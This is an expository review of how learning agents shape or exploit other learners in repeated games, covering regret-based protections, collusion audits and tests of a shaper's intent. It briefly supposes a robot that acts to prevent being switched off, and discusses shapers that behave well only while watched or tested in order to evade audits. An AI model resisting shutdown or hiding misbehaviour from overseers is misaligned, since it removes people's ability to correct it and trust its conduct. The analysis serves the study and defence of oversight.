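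A shaper could identify the usual learner by playing tit-for-tat for whole blocks, since only that learner would gain by cooperating. Even then, the shaper would learn how the learner values its different moves, but not how the learner would fare without it.

Payments reveal more about the learner's payoffs, but they leave the same gap. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let an outside party pay a learner for particular moves. If move A is worth 0.3 more to the learner than move B, paying 0.3 for B makes the two equally attractive. The payer uses its own no-regret algorithm to set payments that keep the learner's total reward as low as possible, while the learner tries to raise it. On average, the payments come to cancel out the differences between the moves, which reveals those differences. Just trying different amounts doesn't work well, because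 the learner's behaviour still reflects earlier payments. The method works with any no-regret learner and also determines the scale of the payoffs, because payments and payoffs share a unit. But it can't recover the part of the payoff that the learner's own move doesn't affect, and the usual learner and the reluctant one differ only in that part.

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) gives an example in which a partner's behaviour may reveal nothing about its payoffs. The partner gets 2 when the AI agent plays A and 4 when it plays B, or the reverse. The partner's own moves don't affect its payoff, so they may carry no information about which case applies. An agent that guesses and sticks to its guess has an even chance of leaving the partner with 2. If the agent instead played each move half the time, it would guarantee the partner an average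 of 3. That would satisfy a floor of 3 without any knowledge of the payoffs, but the agent would never find the improvement to 4.

They also describe a method that can protect a partner without seeing its payoffs. Their example is an AI assistant joining a hospital's surgeons, who already work well together. Each surgeon has low external regret, and any two of them do about as well as they would in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both. The assistant studies records of how the surgeons work together and imitates them for the first few rounds with a new partner. It then picks one of the partner's moves at random, weighted by how often the partner used it. From then on, it plays each of its own moves as often as it did in the rounds where the partner used that move.

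The partner can do as well as before by repeating that move, and because it has low regret, it will do nearly that well or better. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use this to bound how far the partner's expected payoff can fall below its payoff in its least favourable equilibrium of that kind. The bound holds on average over partners, so individual partners can still lose, and the number of records required grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the bound protects a payoff of only 1, because mutual defection is the sole equilibrium. The method also assumes that the assistant's goal is to help. A selfish shaper could imitate the surgeons just as well at first and then commit to whatever gave it the highest payoff.

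## Can the learner's own algorithm protect it?

Training constraints, payments and enforceable agreements all need help from the shaper's designer or someone outside the game. Even without that help, the learner's designer can choose how the learner learns. A well-chosen algorithm can stop a shaper from profiting by changing its play over time, and can secure the learner roughly what it could have guaranteed itself, but it can't guarantee the learner its baseline. In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual protective algorithms also prevent a shaper from teaching the learner to cooperate.

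### How a shaper exploits running totals

Several popular algorithms, including Multiplicative Weights and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, are mean-based. Deng and colleagues call a learner mean-based if, in a game of T rounds, it plays an action with probability at most γ, a small number, whenever that action's total payoff so far is more than γT behind another's.

In their three-action game, the shaper plays Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50, and earns 2 points a round while the learner answers Bottom with Right. The running totals of the learner's actions show why the learner keeps doing so:

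| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | −50 | 0 | Left |
| 55 | 0 | −45 | 0 | Right |
| 75 | −20 | −25 | 0 | Right |
| 100 | −45 | 0 | 0 | (game over) |

Middle is the best reply to Bottom, so the learner should switch to it in round 51. But Middle starts the second half 50 points behind Right and gains only one point on it each round, so it catches up just as the game ends.

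The shaper can't simply repeat this. If it went back to Top after round 100, Left would gain only 0.1 a round and need 450 rounds to catch up with Right, and the shaper would lose 2 points in each. The shaper also needs to know roughly how long the game will last, because if it switches to Bottom too early, Middle takes the lead before the end. Deng and colleagues describe the shaper's general problem as steering the learner's totals, but leave open how to compute the best route.

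The exploited learner breaks even in this game. Hartline describes a result in which a buyer who uses a mean-based algorithm also breaks even when repeatedly facing a seller. The seller can extract everything the buyer would have gained from trading, which is more than the best fixed pricing rule would bring in.

### Capping what the shaper can earn

In the construction that Hartline reviews, a learner can avoid swap regret by running a separate copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each of its actions. Each copy weights a round by the probability that the learner would play that copy's action.

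In the three-action game, the learner first plays Right in round 56, so its record for Right is empty until then. One round against Bottom adds −1 for Left, 1 for Middle and 0 for Right to that record. Middle immediately looks better than Right, and once the learner switches to it, the shaper loses 2 points a round instead of gaining 2.

Deng and colleagues prove that a shaper can't average more than its Stackelberg value against any learner without swap regret. The argument has four steps:

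1. Sort the rounds into piles according to the learner's action.
2. Work out how often the shaper played each of its moves in each pile, and treat those frequencies as a fixed mixed strategy.
3. In every pile, the learner's action must be a best reply to that mixed strategy. Otherwise the learner would have swap regret.
4. The shaper's average in each pile is therefore no higher than its Stackelberg value, and neither is its overall average.

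The mean-based learner fails at the third step. Its pile for Right contains 45 rounds in which the shaper always played Bottom, and the best reply to Bottom is Middle.

Real algorithms only drive swap regret towards zero, and this can take a long time. With three actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the tighter of Hartline's two bounds on swap regret takes about 5,300 rounds to fall to 0.1 per round.

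The shaper can also gain a lot when the learner has only a little regret. In a game adapted from Hartline's, the shaper gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, the learner gets 0.01 if the shaper plays Up and it plays Right, and all other payoffs are 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best reply to any strategy that uses Up is Right. But if the shaper plays Up half the time and the learner always plays Left, the shaper earns 0.5 a round while the learner's regret is only 0.005 a round.

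### A cap on the shaper is not a floor for the learner

The mean-based learner in the three-action game finished with 0. If the shaper's earnings had been capped at its Stackelberg value, the learner would have averaged between 0 and 0.1 a round, depending on which of several equally good strategies the shaper chose. With the cap, then, the shaper earns 0.9 less a round and the learner earns at most 0.1 more.

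Having no external regret guarantees the learner a minimum average payoff, but a low one. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) proves that such a learner averages at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff, a property called individual rationality, and that no algorithm can guarantee more.

In Matching Pennies, that floor is 0, so a no-regret learner would have avoided almost all of the 0.99 a round that Garcia Segura and colleagues' learner lost. In Chicken, a no-regret learner has to swerve when the shaper always goes straight, because going straight too would add 6 points of regret a round. It ends up at the floor of 1, a point below its baseline.

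### Why a no-regret learner stops cooperating

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner's single-round external regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated, so the learner can keep its regret low only by almost never cooperating.

One of the algorithms Hartline reviews, Exponential Weights, starts by giving each action the same probability and gradually shifts probability towards the action with the better running total. Here defection's lead grows by one point a round, whatever the shaper does, so the learner's chance of cooperating falls at a rate the shaper can't influence. In a game of 10,000 rounds, with the learning rate Hartline recommends for that length, the learner cooperates about 333 times on average.

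This protects the learner well against extraction. A shaper that always defects averages 1.10 and leaves the learner with 0.97. Garcia Segura and colleagues' learner, which had no such protection, ended up with 0.10.

But the algorithm that keeps this learner's payoff from falling to nearly 0 also keeps it from rising to 3, because a shaper that plays tit-for-tat can't teach the learner anything either. If the learner cooperates in a fraction c of rounds, it gets 1 + 0.8c against extortion with a factor of 3 and 1 + 2c against tit-for-tat. Once c is close to zero, it gets about 1 against both.

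### Regret that counts the shaper's response

External regret leads the learner away from cooperation because it holds the shaper's moves fixed. Policy regret doesn't. It compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by playing one action throughout, allowing for how the other party would have responded to that action. The table compares the two measures over 20 rounds:

| Shaper | Learner | Learner's payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
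|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | 23 | 0 | 37 |
| Always defects | Always cooperates | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 20 | 0 | 0 |

External regret favours defection against both tit-for-tat and a shaper that always defects. Policy regret favours defection only against the shaper that always defects and cooperation with tit-for-tat, which is what a designer would want.

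No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose one opponent cooperates forever if the learner cooperates in the first round, and otherwise defects forever. A second opponent cooperates forever if the learner defects in the first round, and otherwise defects forever. The learner can't tell them apart before it moves. If it cooperates first and faces the second opponent, it can get at most 1 a round from then on, although defecting from the start would have earned 4. If it defects first and faces the first opponent, it can get at most 1 a round, although always cooperating would have earned 3. A learner can guarantee low policy regret only if the opponent is limited in some way, for example if it reacts only to the last few moves.

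Low policy regret also doesn't prevent extortion. Against an extortioner with a factor of 3, the learner gets 1.8 a round by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting, so a learner that always cooperates has no policy regret.

### When a stronger guarantee lowers the reward

The conflict between regret and reward isn't peculiar to the prisoner's dilemma. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, point out that a player facing another learner affects its own future payoffs, because its moves change what the other learns. They construct a game in which a player can gain by dropping the stronger guarantee against swap regret and keeping only the weaker one against external regret. That player chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

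| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Centre** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

If neither player has swap regret, the row player always averages 0. If the row player guarantees only low external regret, it averages somewhere between 0 and 1, depending on the two algorithms.

It gets 1 as follows. The column player chooses Middle in half the rounds and Right in the other half. The row player answers Middle with Centre two thirds of the time and Bottom one third, and answers Right with Top two thirds of the time and Bottom one third. No single row would have earned more than 1 on average, so the row player has no external regret.

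But it plays Centre against Middle in a third of all rounds, getting 0 where Bottom would have earned 1. A learner that avoided swap regret would correct this mistake, but the correction would lead to further changes in play. If the row player always played Bottom against Middle, the column player would move to Right. The row player's best reply to Right is Top, the column player's best reply to Top is Left, and against Left the row player gets 0 whatever it does.

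The row player's gain may not benefit the column player, who averages 1.33 in this arrangement but could have received as much as 2 if both players had avoided swap regret.

Brown and colleagues also find that two players may not both want to keep algorithms without swap regret. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (an equilibrium in which neither player randomises), at least one of them would do significantly better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games such as Matching Pennies are the main exception. So even when two learners start out equally protected, one often has a reason to start shaping the other.

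Avoiding swap regret can also make it easier for a shaper to learn how the learner will respond. For one family of games, Brown and colleagues prove that a shaper that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can find its best fixed strategy reasonably quickly against any learner without swap regret. Against a particular mean-based learner, the number of rounds required grows exponentially with the number of actions, because the shaper sees that learner's best reply to a move only after the move outweighs the rest of the history of play.

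### Choosing an algorithm for an unknown opponent

A designer usually has to pick the learner's algorithm before knowing what the shaper wants. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare algorithms for this situation. In their model, the learner commits to an algorithm without knowing the shaper's payoffs, and the shaper responds with the long-run plan that suits it best. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well for the learner against every possible shaper and better against some. This definition covers only the learner's results across possible shapers, so a Pareto-optimal algorithm needn't produce Pareto improvements for the two players.

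Each algorithm determines a menu of long-run outcomes from which the shaper can choose. All algorithms without swap regret have the same menu, and every algorithm without external regret allows at least the outcomes on it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that algorithms without swap regret are Pareto-optimal, whereas Multiplicative Weights is not in some games. But infinitely many other algorithms are Pareto-optimal too. Their paper also cites contract settings in which both sides gain if the learner uses an algorithm that the shaper can manipulate.

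A learner can add outcomes to its menu. It follows an agreed schedule of moves for as long as the shaper does, and falls back on its original algorithm if the shaper departs from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner could cooperate until the shaper first defects and then switch permanently to a no-regret algorithm. This gives up the guarantee of low external regret, because the learner may cooperate for the whole game. But a shaper that defects first gains only briefly. The long-run payoffs to the learner depend on how much weight w the shaper puts on the learner's payoff:

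| Shaper | Learner that never cooperates | Learner that cooperates until the shaper defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (w = 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Partly prosocial (w = 0.5) | 4 | 3 |

The selfish shaper cooperates with the second learner because that earns it 3 instead of 1. The prosocial shaper cooperates with both learners because it values cooperating with a defector at 2 and mutual defection at 1.5. Neither learning algorithm is better against both shapers, but with the second, both players earn 3 whichever shaper it faces.

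This is the best protection I can see for the learner in this game, but it depends on the shaper knowing the learner's rule and adapting to it. A shaper already committed to extortion will soon defect, and both players then end up with about 1. A single accidental defection has the same effect.

### Games with private information or several moves

Many interactions are more complicated than a table of moves. In a Bayesian game, such as an auction, players have private information. In an extensive-form game, such as a negotiation, they make several moves in sequence. Ordinary swap regret is hard to define in these games because the same mixed strategy can be made up of different plans. Suppose a player makes two yes-or-no choices and says yes to each half the time. That could be an even mixture of "yes to both" and "no to both", or of "yes, no" and "no, yes". Replacing "yes to both" with another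 plan can change the outcome in the first case but has no effect in the second.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called profile swap regret. Suppose the average joint play is split into parts, with the two players' strategies independent within each part. The learner would have gained some amount by best-responding in each part, and these gains add up to a total for that split. Profile swap regret is the smallest total over all such splits.

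They prove that a learner is non-manipulable in these games exactly when its profile swap regret per round tends to zero. Efficient algorithms can achieve this, but computing the regret from a given record of play is intractable in general, which makes the learner harder to audit from outside.

A 20-round block of the prisoner's dilemma is itself an extensive-form game, in which the learner chooses a policy for the whole block. A learner that minimises regret over such policies can learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat rewards cooperation within the block. But choosing whole policies instead of single moves also exposes the learner to extortion. The Stackelberg value is much higher than in the single-round game, where it is 1. In very long blocks, a shaper committed to a harsh enough rule can get close to 3.67 while leaving the learner just over 1. The learner is still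 non-manipulable, because the shaper gets this with a fixed strategy.

### Several protected learners can still be manipulated

A shaper may face many learners at once, like a marketplace owner whose sellers all use pricing algorithms. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shaper can manipulate a group of learners even if none of them has swap regret.

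In the paper's example, two learners and a shaper each choose 0 or 1. Each learner gets a point for matching the shaper, and the shaper gets a point when the learners disagree. Both learners run the same standard algorithm and see the same history, so they always have the same probability p of playing 1. They choose their moves independently, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

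If the shaper alternates between 0 and 1, it plays each about equally often, so p stays very close to 1/2 and the learners disagree about half the time. If the shaper instead draws its moves at random from a fixed distribution, one number comes up more often, by chance or design, and both learners lean towards it and disagree less often. Alternating therefore earns the shaper more than any fixed strategy. Collina and colleagues prove only a tiny advantage, about 0.00001 points a round by their formula, but it doesn't disappear as the game gets longer. The learners lose nothing compared with facing an even random mixture, since each matches the shaper about half the time either way.

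Learners with a shared private source of random numbers could act as a single learner, and the two-player results would then apply. But competing sellers may not trust each other enough to share one, and regulation often restricts what they can share. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that works without it:

1. The learners keep a running record of the gap between how everyone has actually played and a series of target outcomes.
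2. In each round, they construct an imaginary game. They keep their own payoffs, but the imaginary shaper's payoff is higher for outcomes that would widen the gap.
3. They compute a Nash equilibrium of this game, and each learner plays its own part. The whole equilibrium, including the imaginary shaper's part, becomes the target for that round.
4. They compare the real shaper's move with the target and update the record.

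The imaginary shaper has already chosen the move that widens the gap most, so the real shaper can't move play further in that direction than the target set extends. After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of this set of acceptable outcomes, which is 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. The set contains the outcomes in which the shaper plays a fixed strategy and the learners are in equilibrium with each other, along with averages of such outcomes. A further modification ensures that the shaper can reach every outcome in the set, which completes the proof that the shaper gains nothing by changing its play over time.

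The learners need to know each other's payoffs but not the shaper's. They must also all follow the procedure, although in an extended version each learner monitors its own payoffs and returns to an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm if another learner seems to have defected.

Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round is the slow step, and Collina and colleagues prove that no general method is likely to avoid this difficulty. They take any two-player game and add a shaper that can earn whatever either player would gain by changing its move. The shaper can earn something unless the two players are already in equilibrium. To keep its average earnings close to zero, the learners would have to come close to an equilibrium in some round, so a fast algorithm for protecting them would also find Nash equilibria quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this for games in general.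 Small games are still manageable, and faster methods exist for some auctions.

Even when the learners have enough computing power to run the algorithm, they may reach a poor equilibrium. If the two learners play a Stag Hunt with each other, both hunting hares is an equilibrium, and the algorithm allows them to stay there, getting 1 each instead of the 4 each they would get if both hunted stag.

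## Can helpful and extractive shaping be told apart by watching behaviour?

Someone trying to protect a learner, such as its owner or a regulator, may have only a record of the moves. A single record is rarely enough to tell helpful shaping from extraction. The extraction may not have started yet, or the same moves might have happened without a shaper. The observer may not know the learner's payoffs, or may never have seen how the shaper treats a learner that stops complying. Repeated runs with a comparison group can reveal much more.

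### Extraction that comes later

However long an observer watches, an extractive shaper can behave exactly like a helpful one until the observation ends. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a helpful shaper might play tit-for-tat forever, while an extractive one plays tit-for-tat for 100 rounds and then always defects. Their play looks the same for the first 100 rounds. Watching for 1,000 rounds would expose this extractive shaper, but not one that waits 1,000 rounds before it defects.

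An extractive shaper has good reason to start this way, since it needs a cooperating learner to exploit. The shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained also kept up some cooperation before it took nearly everything. An extractive shaper loses nothing by waiting compared with a helpful one, because both earn 3 a round in the meantime.

A long observation period still helps the learner, because the shaper would have to exploit it fully for more than 200 rounds to cancel what the learner gained from 100 rounds of mutual cooperation. Keeping the end date secret also stops the shaper from timing its switch to exploitation, but the shaper may still switch after the observer has left.

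### The same outcome without a shaper

Suppose that in a recorded game of Chicken, one driver goes straight and the other swerves in every round. A shaper produces this result, but so do two naive learners in about half of their runs, because it is an equilibrium of the game. You therefore can't tell from a single record whether shaping took place.

One driver's dominance is still weak evidence of shaping. Suppose an observer initially thinks the dominant driver is equally likely to be a shaper or a naive learner, and that a shaper would always come out on top. A naive learner would come out on top half the time, so seeing the driver dominate raises the probability of shaping from 1/2 to 2/3. That might justify an investigation, but it isn't enough to conclude that the driver is a shaper.

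### Payoffs the observer doesn't know

Now suppose the record covers 60 rounds of a game like the prisoner's dilemma. Both parties defect for 20 rounds and cooperate for the next 20. In the last 20, the shaper defects while the learner goes on cooperating. This looks like extraction, and with the usual payoffs it is. But the record also fits a learner that benefits from the act of cooperating, like a trainee who gains experience from the work. These are the learner's payoffs in the two cases:

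| | Usual learner cooperates | Usual learner defects | Trainee cooperates | Trainee defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaper cooperates** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Shaper defects** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The usual learner averages 1, 3 and 0 points in the three stages and ends up worse off than it began, while the trainee averages 1, 5 and 2 and ends up better off.

Under each explanation, the learner made a mistake. The usual learner should have gone back to defecting in the last stage, and the trainee should have cooperated in the first stage. Both mistakes are plausible, since a learner can be slow to notice a change or may never have tried the better move.

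Hartline reviews a method that deals with this ambiguity by finding every combination of payoffs and regret that fits the observed play. Here, the learner's moves in the last stage fit two explanations. It may get 0 for cooperating with a defector and have a regret of 1 a round, or it may get 2 and have no regret. An observer who assumes that the learner plays well will pick the second explanation, and so will mistake exploitation for an outcome the learner prefers.

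### Responses nobody has seen

If both parties cooperate in every round, the record contains no information about what the shaper would do after a defection. At least four rules fit it equally well. The table compares what a learner would gain or lose by defecting once and then going back to cooperating, except in the last row, where its best reply is to keep defecting:

| What the shaper does after a defection | Effect on the learner |
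|---|---|
| Ignores it | Gains 1 |
| Defects once (tit-for-tat) | Loses 2 |
| Defects until the learner has cooperated for ten more rounds | Loses 29 |
| Never cooperates again | Loses 2 a round for the rest of the game, after gaining 1 |

The learner gets 3 a round under all four rules as long as it never makes an error. But real learners experiment and make errors, and under the last two rules a single error greatly reduces what the learner gets.

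### Comparing repeated runs

An observer who can repeat the interaction can test whether a shaper is changing the outcome. If unshaped pairs in Chicken reach the shaper's preferred equilibrium half the time, the probability that five independent unshaped runs all reach it is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. All five of Garcia Segura and colleagues' main shaping runs reached it.

That calculation treats "half the time" as exact, but the figure comes from only ten unshaped runs, which split evenly between the two drivers. Allowing for this uncertainty weakens the evidence. Across all 15 runs, ten favoured the first driver, including all five shaped runs. If shaping had made no difference, the chance that all five shaped runs would be among those ten is about 8%.

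The unshaped pairs also have to start from the same habits as the shaped ones. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a running count of outcomes, and it won 80% of runs because of the players' starting habits. At that rate, it would win five runs in a row by chance about a third of the time. When the researchers relabelled the other player's moves, the naive learner lost all five runs.

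The shaper won all five of its runs against a learner with the same relabelled moves. This is a much better comparison because the learner began with the same habits in both groups. If the shaper had made no difference, the chance of all five wins falling in its group would be 1 in 252.

The most reliable design is to randomly assign copies of a learner to either the suspected shaper or a naive partner. If the observer knows the learner's payoffs, the difference in payoffs between the groups estimates how much the shaper helps or harms learners on average. Finding out what the shaper was trying to do requires other tests.

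Weaker shaping takes many more runs to detect. If a shaper gets its way in three quarters of runs instead of half, an observer needs about 55 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The runs also have to be independent, so the shaper can't carry over what it learned from one run to the next. People can't be copied and assigned to both groups, so studies with people need groups large enough for individual differences to average out.

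### Making the learner deviate

An observer can test how a shaper responds to defection by making the learner defect in a few randomly chosen rounds. If the learner is made to defect 20 times and the shaper retaliates every time, the shaper probably leaves fewer than about 14% of defections unpunished. A more forgiving shaper would have less than a 5% chance of retaliating all 20 times.

Probing hurts both parties. Against tit-for-tat, each party loses 2 points per probe, or 40 points over 20 probes. Against a shaper that never forgives, the first probe ends cooperation for good.

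Probing copies in a simulation avoids those losses, but Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give several reasons not to rely on simulated tests of pricing algorithms. A tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the inputs the algorithm meets in real use may be very different. A designer can also hide bad behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with cars that cut their emissions when they detected an official test.

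### High prices without threats

Probes test for punishment, which many economists treat as the mark of collusion between sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier simulations by Calvano and colleagues that fit this view. The pricing algorithms learned to cut their prices when a rival did, and then slowly raise them again.

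But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices can stay high even when neither seller makes threats. In their model, the first seller uses any no-regret algorithm, and the second can draw its prices from a fixed distribution, whatever the first one does.

Suppose two sellers with no costs can post any price from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and the cheaper one makes the sale each round. The second seller posts 1 half the time and 0.50 the other half. If the first seller posts 0.45, it always makes the sale and earns 0.45 a round. If it posts 0.95, it sells only half the time but earns 0.475 a round on average, so it learns to charge 0.95. The second seller then makes the sale whenever it posts 0.50, and earns an average of 0.25 a round. Buyers pay 0.725 on average, although ordinary competition would push the price close to zero.

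The second seller has changed what the first one learns, and both earn more than they would by competing. A probe would not detect this influence, because the second seller never reacts to anything.

In the general theorem, the second seller only needs a pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random prices would. Both sellers then earn a fixed fraction of a monopolist's revenue, and buyers pay at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can prove only a small value for that fraction of the price, but they have numerical evidence that it is about 0.74 or more. If the first seller's algorithm also avoids swap regret, the second can choose a fixed distribution of prices such that neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm.

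### Auditing prices for regret

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that doesn't depend on finding threats. It measures the swap regret of a seller's prices, which they call calibrated regret. The audit has four steps:

1. The seller's algorithm logs the probability it gave to each price in every round, the price it posted, and how much it sold.
2. The auditor estimates what the other prices would have sold, giving more weight to prices the algorithm rarely posts. If the algorithm had a 5% chance of posting 0.60, a round in which it did so counts twenty times.
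3. The auditor calculates the seller's regret for every production cost that seems plausible and keeps the lowest result.
4. The auditor adds a margin for sampling error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a chosen target.

In the original version, the algorithm must post each available price some of the time. These random prices act as probes during real business, so a seller can't behave well only in a laboratory test.

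The audit needs a great deal of data. Hartline and colleagues' formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds for ten prices between 0 and 1, each posted at least 1% of the time, with a regret target of 0.05 and 95% confidence. This is an upper bound, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the method is best suited to busy online markets. It also works over a fixed number of rounds, and the paper leaves open whether an audit could run continuously.

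*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that sellers try every price. The auditor assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought. Two sellers that always charge 0.60 can't pass by never trying 0.55, because the auditor assumes that 0.55 would have sold to everyone. An honest seller can also fail if it never posts its highest price. The auditor assumes that this price would have sold as much as the next lower price tried, and the seller's records can't show that it would have sold nothing.

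A test for external regret would be easier to pass, but it misses some collusion. In an example from the 2024 paper, one seller always charges 0.66. Its rival can recognise buyers who won't pay much, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned the rival more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, so it has swap regret. The 2025 paper proves that collusion can pass an external-regret test even without private information. One seller can manipulate a mean-based rival into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds, and both end up with almost no external regret.

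### What passing the audit shows

A seller that passes was close to making its best response in every situation its prices distinguish, assuming some plausible production cost. If every seller does this at its true cost, prices end up close to the competitive level.

This also answers much of the objection about collusion without threats. In the small example above, the second seller earns 0.25 a round but would earn 0.90 by always undercutting its rival with a price of 0.90, so it would fail the audit. As Hartline and colleagues point out, the sellers can't both be free of swap regret while keeping prices above the competitive level. But this protects buyers only if every seller has to pass. Auditing just the first seller would miss the problem, because that seller is making its best response.

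Passing is weaker evidence when the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs. The 2025 paper simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 that used Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method. After a million rounds, they usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012. If its cost had been 0.3, the same record would have implied a regret of about 0.003. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its true cost but passes if the auditor considers 0.3 plausible. The paper suggests investigating each market to narrow the range of plausible costs.

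The audit also covers only the run that produced the data. An algorithm might secretly flip a coin at the start to decide whether to collude. If the coin comes up "compete", the seller passes, although the same algorithm would have colluded half the time. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test based on a single record can reliably estimate an algorithm's regret across all the ways it might have behaved. A seller that is bad at setting prices also has high regret, so failing the audit doesn't prove collusion.

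Even when the audit works perfectly, it can give the wrong answer for someone worried about the learner rather than the buyers. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player's swap regret per round equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates. Garcia Segura and colleagues' exploitative shaper cooperated in only about 3% of rounds after training, so its regret was about 0.03 and it would easily pass. A shaper that taught its learner to cooperate and kept cooperating itself would have a regret of 1 and fail. Failing it would make sense if the two players were sellers, whose cooperation harms buyers, but not if the aim is to protect a learner that gains from cooperating.

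## Can an audit establish what the shaper is trying to do?

An auditor who can change the shaper's situation and watch how it responds will learn more than one who has only a record of its moves. Such an audit can give good evidence that a shaper disregards the learner's losses. It gives weaker evidence that a shaper cares about those losses, because a shaper might treat the learner well only while it thinks someone is testing it.

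### Intended outcomes and side effects

According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. For example, suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends the growth.

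Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he could get the money without a fire, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect the money. But he would still set the fire even if something else were certain to destroy the car, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

Some actions have several reasons behind them, none of which would be enough alone. The full definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes that together would make the alternative just as good, with nothing unnecessary in the set. In a causal model, which maps how the agent's decision affects other things and finally its own utility U, the condition is

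E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π].

Here π is the agent's policy, π′ is an alternative and Y is the set of outcomes. The model represents the agent's own beliefs, so an agent can't intend something it doesn't believe it can affect.

Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender system that earns 1 point if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Half of users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and they watch anything that matches their preference or is addictive. The system can get a perfect score by showing people what they like or by showing everyone addictive content. Showing only comedy would earn 0.5 on average, but 1 if users were guaranteed to watch. By the definition, the system therefore intends users to watch under either perfect policy, so the definition doesn't distinguish the helpful policy from the manipulative one. If a user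 falls asleep with the app running, the system gets its point without intending the outcome, because it did nothing to cause it.

The definition also covers instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and if someone tries to switch it off first, it also intends to prevent that. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal model has a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility. But a path alone doesn't prove intention, which also depends on the payoffs.

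### The learner's loss as a side effect

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, helpful and extractive shapers can both intend the learner to cooperate. A selfish shaper earns 3 a round from tit-for-tat once the learner cooperates, but only 1 from always defecting, because the learner then defects too. If the learner were guaranteed to cooperate, the shaper would earn 4 by always defecting, so it plays tit-for-tat to get the learner to cooperate.

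A shaper that values the learner's points as much as its own also intends the cooperation. To this shaper, tit-for-tat is worth 6 a round, and always cooperating is worth only 4 because the learner then defects. If the learner were guaranteed to cooperate, always cooperating would also be worth 6.

Suppose the learner always cooperates, and a selfish shaper defects to get 4 instead of 3. The shaper would still prefer 4 to 3 if the learner were certain to get 0 either way, so the learner's loss counts as a side effect, like Alice's car.

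An extractive shaper may intend the learner to gain for a while. When it rewards a cooperative move by cooperating, it gives up a point so that the learner gets 3 instead of 0 and learns to repeat the move. It intends that gain, because it would defect if the learner were going to get the 3 anyway. So finding that a shaper intended its learner to gain doesn't prove goodwill.

Ward and colleagues' definition covers what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it may not want the passengers to die, but indirectly intends their deaths. An audit that tests only for direct intent would clear most extractive shapers, so auditors also have to check which harms the shaper foresaw and accepted.

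A shaper might not foresee anything, however. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a legal definition on which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper notes that this definition is hard to apply to a model-free agent, because such an agent learns which actions are rewarded without learning to predict their effects. M-FOS, the long-horizon shaper that exploited naive learners, is model-free, so an auditor may find no prediction of the learner's loss in it. Even then, the auditor can still ask whether the people who trained it foresaw the loss.

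### Inferring intention from behaviour

An auditor usually can't see what an agent believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. The auditor fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions are equivalent if the agent always responds optimally when an outcome is fixed, and changes its policy only when it gains by it.

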